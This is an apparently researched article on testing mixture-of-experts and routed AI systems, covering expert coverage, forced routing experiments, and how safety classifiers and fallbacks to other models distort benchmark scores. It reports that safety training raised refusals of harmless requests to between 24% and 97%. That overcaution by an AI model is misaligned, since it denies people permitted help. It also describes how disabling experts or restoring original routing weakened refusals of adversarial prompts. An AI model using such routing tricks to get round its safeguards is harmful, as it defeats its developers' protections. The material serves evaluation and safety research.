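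In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted paths rather than individual experts, using a smaller model with 24 layers of 16 experts. Its routers pick four experts at a time, but they recorded only the highest-scoring one in each layer, which leaves about 10²⁹ possible paths. Over 7.18 million tokens of text, they found 6.26 million different paths.

At least 5.3 million of those paths must have occurred exactly once. Under Good–Turing, a standard statistical method, the estimated chance that the next token takes a new path equals the share of tokens whose path occurred once, which is at least 74% here. So even after 7 million tokens, about three quarters of new tokens would take an untested path.

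Gu and colleagues emphasise that tokens cluster in a small fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths, but 7 million tokens could not have taken more than a tiny fraction of them however they were routed. The most common paths do specialise, for example in punctuation or people's names.

Many paths may differ in ways that hardly matter. Gu and colleagues limited a variant of the model to its 500 most common paths early in training, then continued training it. It averaged 48.9% on a set of language tasks, compared with 48.7% without the limit. With only 10 paths, the average fell to 46.2%. A tester could run each of 500 paths thousands of times, but nobody knows whether a much larger model could be limited to that many without losing ability.

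### From code coverage to neuron coverage

In software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. Tests can't reveal an error in a branch they never run. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that tests which run more statements are more likely to find faults.

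Code coverage is of little use for an ordinary neural network. The program consists mostly of the same few lines of arithmetic, and almost any input runs them all. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes as the counterpart of statement coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test input / all neurons

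where t is a chosen threshold, such as 0.25. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. DeepXplore also generates new test inputs. It searches for inputs on which several networks disagree and which also raise neuron coverage.

Later measures are finer. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes DeepGauge, which records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides that range into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 and there are ten equal sections, two tests that give it outputs of 0.5 and 7.2 cover two of the ten.

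The comparison with software has a weakness. An untested branch of a program has not run, but a network without experts computes every neuron on every input, so an "uncovered" neuron has run and only given a low output.

Researchers soon questioned whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. As its title indicates, the 2019 paper that describes DeepGauge found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness to small changes in the input. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered an explanation for the earlier successes. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial inputs were spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. A program that searches for adversarial inputs would therefore find failures anyway, and the accompanying rise in coverage may not have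 helped.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, isolated the effect of neuron coverage by adding a term that rewards higher coverage to existing programs that generate adversarial inputs. Higher coverage led to fewer detected faults, less natural inputs, and wrong answers that favoured some classes more heavily. If coverage were useful, the added term should have produced better tests.

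Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied whether coverage helps to improve a network. They generated inputs with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided program, and retrained networks on them. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks' quality did not rise with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than a standard gradient-based method that ignores coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, critically reviewed a newer coverage measure that works layer by layer.

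These experiments are good evidence against raising coverage for its own sake, but weaker evidence about gaps in coverage, especially in a mixture-of-experts model. If no test input selected an expert, that expert did not run, so the test provides no information about its output. A low count for an expert is therefore a useful warning, even though a high count does not show that the expert works.

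A count for a whole expert can also be too coarse. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selects between 1% and 12.5% of a model's neurons for each subject area and examines which experts contain them. A minority of experts holds most of a subject's selected neurons, and many hold few or none. The paper calls this share "coverage", but it describes where neurons are, not what a test has run. The location of these neurons still matters to a tester because questions on one subject may run an expert often but make little use of the neurons in it that another subject needs.

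### What a number of clean runs can establish

The earlier estimate for an exit with 10 correct answers out of 10 extends to any part and any number of runs. If a part has run n times without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Runs without failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
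|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit from 0.10% to about 0.16%. The top row applies to most of the paths that Gu and colleagues counted, because they ran only once. Even a run without a failure would rule out almost no failure rates for such a path. Conclusions about paths have to rest on the assumption that similar paths behave similarly.

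The formula assumes that the runs are independent and represent the inputs the system will receive in use. Tokens from one text are not independent. When Mixtral writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, each expert runs 250 times on average, so 12 answers give the average expert 3,000 runs. But a tester who finds all 12 answers acceptable has only 12 results, and the rate of bad answers could still be 22%. Counting the prompts that reached an expert is therefore better than counting the tokens.

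Like a calibration set, clean runs set a limit only for the kinds of input they included. If developers later retrain the router, each expert will receive a different mix of tokens, so the old limit may no longer hold even though the expert's weights are the same.

It is also unclear what would count as a failure of one expert. A tester can judge an answer, but hundreds of experts contributed to it. If 3,000 varied prompts all run nearly every expert and all the answers are good, every expert gets the same upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate. But that figure limits the rate of bad answers from the whole system under its usual routing, and it would not apply to an expert that ran with a different set of other experts.

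Checking many parts requires more runs of each part. If each of 256 experts has its own 95% limit, some of those limits could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident that all of them hold, a cautious tester would replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/256. Each expert then needs about 8,500 clean runs, instead of 3,000, for a limit of 0.1%.

### Running experts that the router did not choose

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) used forced runs to test alternative sets of experts in four open models. Their main example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, so a single layer allows about 1.4 trillion sets.

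They started with the model's own correct solutions to hard maths problems. At one token and one layer, they replaced the chosen set of experts with a different set of eight from the 32 highest-scoring experts, then ran the rest of the model as usual. They did this for 32 alternative sets and compared the resulting probabilities of the next token in the correct solution.

For 79% of tokens in the last layer, the choice of experts hardly mattered, because the alternatives gave the right token an average probability above 90%. For the 7% that Yoon and colleagues call fragile, that average was 50% or less. The router's own choice was the best of the 33 sets for only 0.8% of these tokens. It gave the right token an average probability of 40%, compared with 61% for the best set. In the other three models, the gap on fragile tokens was 12 to 25 percentage points.

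Yoon and colleagues trace this to training. The usual loss depends only on the experts that ran, so training, like testing, gives no signal about whether an expert outside the chosen set would have done better. A separate loss term spreads tokens evenly among experts, but it doesn't depend on how well each would have handled a particular token.

These numbers are weaker evidence that the router chooses badly than they seem. As with Kaya and colleagues' count of correct exits, the best of 33 sets is known only in hindsight and benefits from chance. A randomly chosen set would be the best 3% of the time and among the top ten 30% of the time. The router's set was among the top ten for 37% of fragile tokens, so it was rarely the best but not generally poor. Yoon and colleagues found stronger evidence when they retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the weights.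 This changed the success rates of two models on competition maths problems, so at least some of the errors depend on routing and not on what the experts can do.

Testers can't force experts at random, because this produces failures in combinations that the router would never choose. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts in every layer of their ordinary model, its perplexity rose by about 5,300%. Yoon and colleagues avoided most of this problem by drawing alternatives only from experts that the router had already scored highly.

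### Safety and the choice of experts

If harmful requests used their own small group of experts, a tester could concentrate on that group. Siddiky found little sign of such a group in Mixtral. Of the 256 experts, 216 handled similar shares of tokens from harmful and harmless prompts, 22 handled a noticeably larger share from harmless prompts, and 18 handled a noticeably larger share from harmful ones. Siddiky used only ten prompts of each kind and chose the cut-offs for these categories after inspecting the data, so some of those 40 differences may be due to chance.

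How often an expert runs is also a poor guide to its influence. On the average harmless prompt, the 151 most-used experts accounted for 80% of selections. Siddiky measured influence by how much small changes in the router's weights for an expert would affect the model's prediction error. By this measure, 52 experts accounted for 80% of the total, and the most influential were in the last layers.

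Siddiky then switched off small groups of experts and gave the model 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 with one group off, and from 34 to 22 with another. In the first test, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way, which could happen by chance about 8% of the time. The second test is more convincing, with 15 changes to compliance and 3 to refusal. However, the unaltered model's own refusals differed by 10 between the two tests, and Siddiky did not compare the results with switching off five experts at random. The study is preliminary evidence that refusals depend on which experts run, but it does not reliably identify the experts responsible.

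Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, built a system whose safety depends on the router by design. They added 18 experts to the language model Mistral-7B, each a small set of extra weights trained only on harmful answers about one topic. They then froze the experts and trained a router on 800 safe and informative answers. An automatic judge rated 90.8% of the full system's answers safe, compared with 17.4% for the original model. The individual experts, run without the router, averaged 2.8% safe answers.

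The low figure results from how the experts were trained, so it is not evidence that Mixtral's experts would be unsafe individually. But it does show how little expert coverage can reveal about safety. In a version that used one expert per token, every expert handled at least 2.3% of the work, so a coverage report would have shown 100% without revealing that the experts were unsafe without the router.

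The safety score also needs care, because uninformative answers can count as safe. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained the router with 18 random, untrained experts, 80.7% of answers on four topics still counted as safe, but the answers scored only 1.1 out of 10 for informativeness. The full system's answers scored about 8, so its safety did not come from giving uninformative answers.

Ordinary safety training can also leave a model dependent on its routing. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this with a forced run on OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers. They recorded which experts the original model used while it read adversarial prompts. After safety training, they made the new model use those same experts for the prompt and then let it write its answer normally. The table gives the share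 of answers that a judge rated harmless, for three kinds of adversarial prompt:

| Version and routing | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Ordinary safety training, new routing | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary safety training, original routing | 61% | 54% | 55% |
| Routing-aware training, new routing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Routing-aware training, original routing | 94% | 96% | 96% |

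A test with the new routing alone would have shown no difference between the two kinds of training. Liang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had worked partly by routing inputs away from the experts involved in harmful answers, without correcting those experts.

Their remedy, RASA, pairs each adversarial prompt that succeeds with a plain version of the same request that the model refuses. For each expert it calculates

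difference = P(expert runs | adversarial version) − P(expert runs | refused version)

and selects the experts with the largest differences. Training then alternates between two steps. One step freezes the routers and trains only the selected experts to refuse. The other freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat the adversarial version more like the refused one.

The comparison in the table is somewhat biased in RASA's favour. By a standard measure of distance, ordinary training had moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA had, so restoring the original routing disturbed the ordinarily trained model much more. Some of that model's decline might come from experts receiving tokens they were no longer trained to handle.

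Another experiment avoids this difficulty. When Liang and colleagues restored the old weights of the selected experts in the RASA model, the harmless share fell from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts left it at 92%. Putting only the retrained experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%. The selected experts matter, but neither swap accounted for the full difference between the two models, which suggests that other parts contribute too.

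RASA's protection was often narrow. After training on one kind of adversarial prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless answers to 100% of prompts of that kind, but to only 0% and 6% of the other two kinds, about the same as before training. Training on all three kinds brought every score to 100%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 24%. Ordinary safety training led to refusals of 50% to 97% of harmless requests, and this over-refusal partly explains its near-perfect scores in the table.

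## Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 and benchmarks answered by more than one model

Some commercial services choose among whole models, whereas the router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses among parts of one network. Two questions typed into the same chat window may therefore go to different models. A benchmark score published under the product's name then combines the results of several models, in proportions that depend on the benchmark.

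### GPT-5's router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system of several models. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions in ChatGPT, and a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking handles harder ones. A router picks between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model takes over.

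OpenAI continually retrains the router on signals from use, including when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. A test of the router's choices could therefore become outdated even if the models stayed the same. The card does not list safety among these signals, so the router may have the same weakness as Ouro's exit gate, which was trained only on prediction error.

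The card reports results separately for each model, and some of the differences are large:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult health conversations, score | 46.2% | 40.3% | 25.5% |
| Short factual questions, correct | 55% | 22% | 46% |
| Short factual questions, false answer | 40% | 26% | 47% |

On adversarial prompts about non-violent crime, 0.5% of gpt-5-thinking's answers were unsafe, compared with 6.6% of gpt-5-main's. The rate for ChatGPT as a whole depends on the router. If it sent half of these prompts to each model at random, about 3.6% of the answers would be unsafe. If it sent 90% of them to gpt-5-main, the figure would be 6.0%. The card does not give the real shares, and the overall shares would not be enough to calculate the rate, because the router does not assign prompts at random. It might send most adversarial prompts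 to gpt-5-thinking because they look complicated, or to gpt-5-main because they look easy.

The choice of model can also affect which safeguards apply. OpenAI describes a two-stage monitor for biological threats that covers all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but does not mention gpt-5-main in that description.

The mini models also need as much testing as the larger ones, because they can succeed where the larger ones fail. In one simulated network attack, gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded without hints in 2 of 30 attempts, while gpt-5-thinking never did.

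The GPT-5 system card reports no test of the router's choices. Outside testers tried the finished product in ChatGPT, and some of their conversations may have passed through the router, but they focused on gpt-5-thinking. Developers reach the reasoning models directly through the API, the interface programs use to call a model, so a benchmark run that way skips the router. Running each prompt on both models would show how often the router picks the one with the worse or less safe answer.

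OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it planned to combine these abilities in a single model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported that OpenAI released two models together in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The joint release does not show whether ChatGPT now routes between them, and the 2025 figures can't replace a test of the current system.

### How Fable 5 hands over a request

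Claude Fable 5 switches to another model for safety reasons rather than because a request is difficult. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 is for a small group of vetted partners and has some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor).

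What happens to a flagged request depends on where the user sends it:

- In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and a notice informs the user.
- In the API, the default is a refusal with a stated reason. Developers can switch on a fallback to Opus 4.8, and the response then shows that it happened.
- In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is automatic and users can't configure it. The software records an event each time.

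At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned them conservatively and expected them to flag some harmless requests.

A single answer can come from both Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, by three Anthropic employees (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), describes blocks in the middle of an answer. If the fallback is on, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable has already produced. For cybersecurity, a probe first screens Fable's internal activations, which exist only if the model is running, and a second model then judges anything the probe flags. The claim in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter *The Batch*, that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5 therefore can't be true in general.

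### Safeguards that users could not see

For the first two days, Fable 5's safeguards for frontier language-model development let it answer such requests, but less effectively. The original system card warned that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A longer quotation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) lists possible methods, including changing the prompt, steering the model's internal states and adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

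The policy was public, but a user could not tell when it applied. Recording which model answered would not have helped, because no other model took over. The effect on a general benchmark was probably negligible, because the policy affected so little traffic. A benchmark on building language models would have been much more likely to trigger the safeguard, so a low score might have reflected the safeguard instead of the model's ability.

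After complaints from researchers and developers, Anthropic reversed the decision. It told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a longer statement quoted by Willison, it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce few false alarms. Flagged requests of this kind would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other areas. The revised system card of June 11 describes only the new arrangement, except in its chapter on model welfare, which discusses the old one.

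### What evaluators did with refused tasks

Evaluators had to decide how to score tasks that Fable 5 did not finish alone. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before release, switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8 and counted that model's answers. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the firm's ten-test Intelligence Index, about five points ahead of the best model from another company. Fallbacks occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. That share is larger than the lead, so counting those answers could have affected the ranking.

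Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, one part of the index, with a fallback on 9% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answered between 44 and 53 correctly without a fallback, depending on how many of the nine fallback answers were correct. Its accuracy on the 91 questions without a fallback was between 48% and 58%.

Vals AI, another evaluation company, also used the fallback for its main scores. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model's rank fell from 2nd to 94th.

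The two scores imply that Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower bound is the share for which the Opus 4.8 fallback earned credit (93.18 − 55.56), and the upper bound is the total share that failed under the stricter rule. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it did not refuse. The score of 55.56% fairly describes what a developer gets without a fallback, but it is a very poor estimate of how much science the model knows.

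The choice made little difference to Vals's overall index score, which was 75.14% under one rule and 74.92% under the other. An operator who saw only that score would not know how strongly the choice affected science questions.

Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both models completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those had counted as zero for Fable 5, its average would have been 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then have had the higher average if it scored more than about 32 out of 100, on average, on those 26 tasks.

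The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, did not produce a verified score for Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic keeps all prompts to the model for 30 days as a requirement of use.

Vals AI later published *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which gives enough detail about that updated model to calculate all three kinds of score for the same run. On SRE Bench, a benchmark for site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. The overall score was 22.90% (60 tasks), or 10.69% (28 tasks) when fallbacks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, while 32 of the 195 tasks with a fallback were solved. The same calculation works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, where 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback.

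| Treatment of tasks with a fallback | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the final result | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Count as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Leave out | 41.8% | 86.5% |

On SRE Bench, the highest of the three scores is almost four times the lowest, although the model's answers are the same in each row. The score that leaves tasks out covers only about a quarter of the benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 would do on the rest.

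### Why the scores on Agents' Last Exam do not compare the two models

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks, developed with more than 250 industry experts. Its evaluators reported Fable 5's results in two groups. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap of 5.2 percentage points doesn't establish how much better Fable is than Opus. The classifiers diverted mainly science tasks. If those tasks were harder, the pass rate could have been lower even with no difference between the models. The switch also came in the middle of a task, so the 17.6% measures work that Fable began and Opus finished. Opus might have done better or worse if it had started from the beginning.

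Comparing models by their scores on the different tasks each one answered can be misleading. Suppose one model would solve 25% of ordinary tasks and 10% of science tasks, and another would solve 20% and 15%. If the first answers only the ordinary tasks and the second only the science tasks, their logged scores would be 25% and 15%. The first model would look ten points better, although it would have scored five points lower than the second on the science tasks.

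The fairer comparison uses the same tasks for both models. On the tasks that Fable handled alone, Opus 4.8 apparently passed 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. That suggests Fable has a real advantage over Opus on those tasks, but the comparison doesn't cover the diverted ones. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks, nearly the same rate, so the diverted tasks do not seem to have been harder for that model, though they could still have been harder for Claude models.

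The published figures also do not fit together. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the share of refused tasks at about 35% and the combined pass rate at 22.0%. With 35% of tasks in the diverted group, the combined rate would be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%

A combined rate of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, but there is no way to tell without the counts.

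### Ability, service and behaviour on flagged requests

Much of the disagreement about Fable 5's scores comes from treating three questions as one: what the underlying model can do, what users receive, and what the model would do on requests the classifiers flag.

Tests of Mythos 5 are the best evidence of Claude Fable 5's ability, because the two have the same weights and partners can use Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic ran many of its benchmarks on Mythos 5, which scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most evaluators had no access to it, so they could not check these scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* states that nobody could evaluate Mythos 5 independently without a public release, but Anthropic's card includes tests by METR, a research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute.

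The success rate a user can expect depends on their requests and settings. As in a network with early exits, the overall rate is an average of the rates on each path, weighted by how many tasks take it. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 succeeded on 41.8% of the tasks that ran without a fallback and 16.4% of those that used one. Fallbacks occurred on 74% of tasks, which gives the published score of 22.9%. A user whose work triggered a fallback on only 10% of tasks could expect about 39%, if the tasks in each group resembled those in the benchmark. If that user had not switched the fallback on, every flagged task would fail and the rate would be about 38%.

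The share of flagged tasks varies so much that no benchmark can stand for all users. The figures for Fable 5 are:

| Setting | Share flagged or diverted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, according to Anthropic | under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's index | about 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Anthropic | 20.9% of trials |
| GPQA Diamond, calculated from Vals's scores | 38% to 44% of questions |
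| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | 99.3% of attempts |

The first row counts sessions and the others count tasks or attempts, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A session may contain many requests, and a single flag puts the whole session in the 5%. Fable's results without a fallback are probably a good guide for most users, but Opus 4.8's results may be a better guide for a biologist or a security researcher.

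To learn what Fable would do on flagged requests, a tester has to force the same weights to run on them. Tests of Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguard lifted come closest to this. ExploitBench, for example, measures how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so nearly all of Mythos 5's results concern tasks that Fable's users can't complete with Fable alone. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of 16 steps, and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

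ProgramBench, in which a model must recreate a program without seeing its source code, also falls within the blocked topics. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on the number of working sessions, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5.

Anthropic also gave no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, reasoning that the classifiers fire so consistently that its performance must be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The launch announcement gives some support for this, reporting that Fable made no progress on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests when flagged responses were blocked instead of passed to Opus. However, the flags on ExploitBench came after an average of 27 turns. With the fallback on, Opus would take over work that Fable had started, and neither Mythos 5's score nor Opus 4.8's measures that combination.

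Terminal-Bench offers weak evidence that combining models can affect performance. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If Fable matched Mythos on trials without a fallback, the 3.7-point gap between them must come from the 20.9% of trials with one. The success rate on those trials would be about 18 points below Mythos's rate on the same tasks, yet Opus 4.8 was only 5.3 points behind Mythos over the whole benchmark. Opus may be unusually weak on the flagged tasks, or taking over partway may lower its success rate. Chance is also plausible, because the benchmark has only 89 different tasks. Running Opus 4.8 from the start on each flagged task would help separate these possibilities.

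A model's behaviour on flagged requests also includes its willingness to help. Bricken and colleagues distinguish a block by a classifier from a refusal by the model. If a classifier misses a harmful request, only the model's own training can prevent an answer, and tests with the classifiers on seldom reach that situation. Anthropic largely used Mythos 5 to examine the model's responses to harmful requests and its general conduct. Its assessment of alignment risk treats Fable's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, and relies partly on the earlier assessment of Opus. The card also includes an investigation of Fable with its safeguards on, which is the only way to observe the models and classifiers working together.

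### Recording which model answered

Evaluators cannot answer any of these questions from a log that contains only the requested model's name. Anthropic's API returns three things that help: a field naming the model that finally answered, a marker in the text showing where a switch took place, and a usage record listing each model's attempt.

The marker alone is unreliable. After a fallback, the API can send later turns of the conversation straight to Opus 4.8, and those turns contain no marker because no switch happens in them. If a classifier flags the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and Opus answers from then on, a program that counts markers finds one fallback, although Opus answered eight turns. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend the usage record.

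The UK AI Security Institute builds this bookkeeping into Inspect, its software for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes the procedure:

1. The tester names the model to evaluate and up to three fallback models, which Inspect passes to the API. For Fable 5, the only permitted fallback is Opus 4.8.
2. For every response, Inspect stores the model that produced it. If that was a fallback, it also stores the model the tester requested and the number of requests the fallback handled. This includes later turns that went straight to the fallback.
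3. Inspect adds up the fallbacks for each sample, which is one attempt at one benchmark task, and shows the total in its results.
4. The tester can then filter the samples and calculate separate scores.

The totals include fallbacks by helper agents and by models that grade the answers, so a sample with a fallback may contain an answer written entirely by Fable. The records for each response show which case applies. If several agents work on a task, a refusal moves only the agent that received it to Opus while the others continue on Fable, so labeling the whole task "Fable" or "Opus" would be wrong.

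The API returns the topic that triggered a classifier, such as cybersecurity or biology, only if the response ends in a refusal. When the fallback succeeds, the topic is missing, so a tester who wants to know why requests were flagged has to run them without a fallback.

By default, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary response, so it typically scores zero and looks the same as a failed attempt in the results. Testers can have refusals reported as errors instead, but they must then also set Inspect to continue after errors, because it otherwise stops the whole evaluation at the first one.

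A model's score can also depend on where the tester runs it. Inspect's fallback option works with Anthropic's own API, except in batch mode, but not through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In those cases, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. A tester who overlooked the warning could run GPQA Diamond with the same settings on two services and get something like Vals's two scores, 93% and 56%.

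Even a complete record shows only which model answered each task. It omits what Fable would have produced on the diverted tasks, which an evaluator without access to Mythos 5 can only estimate.

### The re-release, Fable 5.1 and later models

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launch and later restored it. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the evaluation company Mercor reports that the model restored under the name Fable 5 scored 54.8% on the company's software engineering benchmark, about ten points lower than in June. On a benchmark of professional office work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before.

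Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless coding requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. The uneven drop across tasks is consistent with this. Scores for connecting software systems fell by only 2 points, while those for finding faults from a running system's records fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. If the classifier explains the larger fall, it made the difference between success and failure on about one in five of the fault-finding tasks and diverted at least that many. Mercor does not report the number of fallbacks, which would be a direct check. Whatever the cause, scores for "Fable 5" should be reported with the date of the test.

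Fable 5.1 was released on September 1, and Vals ran it with two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, so up to three models could contribute to one score. A few days later, Vals ranked it first on a set of five language-model research tasks, with 35.03%. Those tasks are close to a topic that Anthropic's classifiers cover, but Vals did not report how many times a fallback model answered.

Fallbacks have also spread beyond the Fable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the rules for two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

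| Topic | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier language-model development | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | Blocked | Blocked |

Only higher-risk requests within these topics trigger a switch. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, a notice explains each switch and a label names the model that answered. The less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

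The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the same question can trigger a fallback in one setting but not in another. Anthropic is also working to factor in how much it trusts each account. If that changes which requests the classifiers flag, an evaluator may get answers from a different mix of models than an ordinary user would, even with identical prompts.

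The June 2026 rankings are now mainly of historical interest. On a newer, 122-task version of Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a pass rate of 45.9%, and Opus 5.5 level with the Chinese model Kimi 3.1 Pro at 43.4%. The attribution problem remains, because science tasks like those that diverted Fable 5 could also move Opus 5.5 to an older model. Each task is worth about 0.8 points, so a handful of fallbacks could account for the three-task gap between first and second place.

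## Cascade logs and the answers nobody recorded

Even a log that names the model behind every answer doesn't include the answers that uncalled models would have given. With Claude Fable 5, these answers are missing for requests that a safety classifier diverted. In a cascade built to save money, the large model's answers are usually missing for most requests, because the savings come from not calling it. Researchers in medicine and criminal justice faced the same problem long before language models existed, and most of their remedies also work for cascades.

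### How FrugalGPT decides when to stop

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, worked with 12 commercial language models whose prices differed enormously. Reading ten million tokens cost $0.20 with GPT-J and $30 with GPT-4. Their cascade puts three models in order. When model i answers request q with aᵢ, a scoring function g rates the answer between 0 and 1, and the cascade returns the first answer for which

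g(q, aᵢ) > τᵢ

If neither of the first two answers passes, the user gets the third model's answer. The scorer is a small language model, DistilBERT, trained on questions with known answers to estimate whether an answer is correct. An optimiser then chooses the models, their order and the thresholds that give the best accuracy within a budget.

One task was to judge from a financial headline which way the price of gold was moving. The optimiser put GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise the cascade called J1-L, another inexpensive model, and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the rest. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was about 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can beat its largest model because small models are sometimes right where the large one is wrong. GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of all the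 headlines.

Chen and colleagues could calculate that 6% because they had run every model on the same labelled headlines. A cascade in service records much less. If GPT-J gives a wrong answer with a score of 0.97, neither of the other models runs, and the log contains nothing to show that the answer was wrong.

### Medical tests and bail decisions

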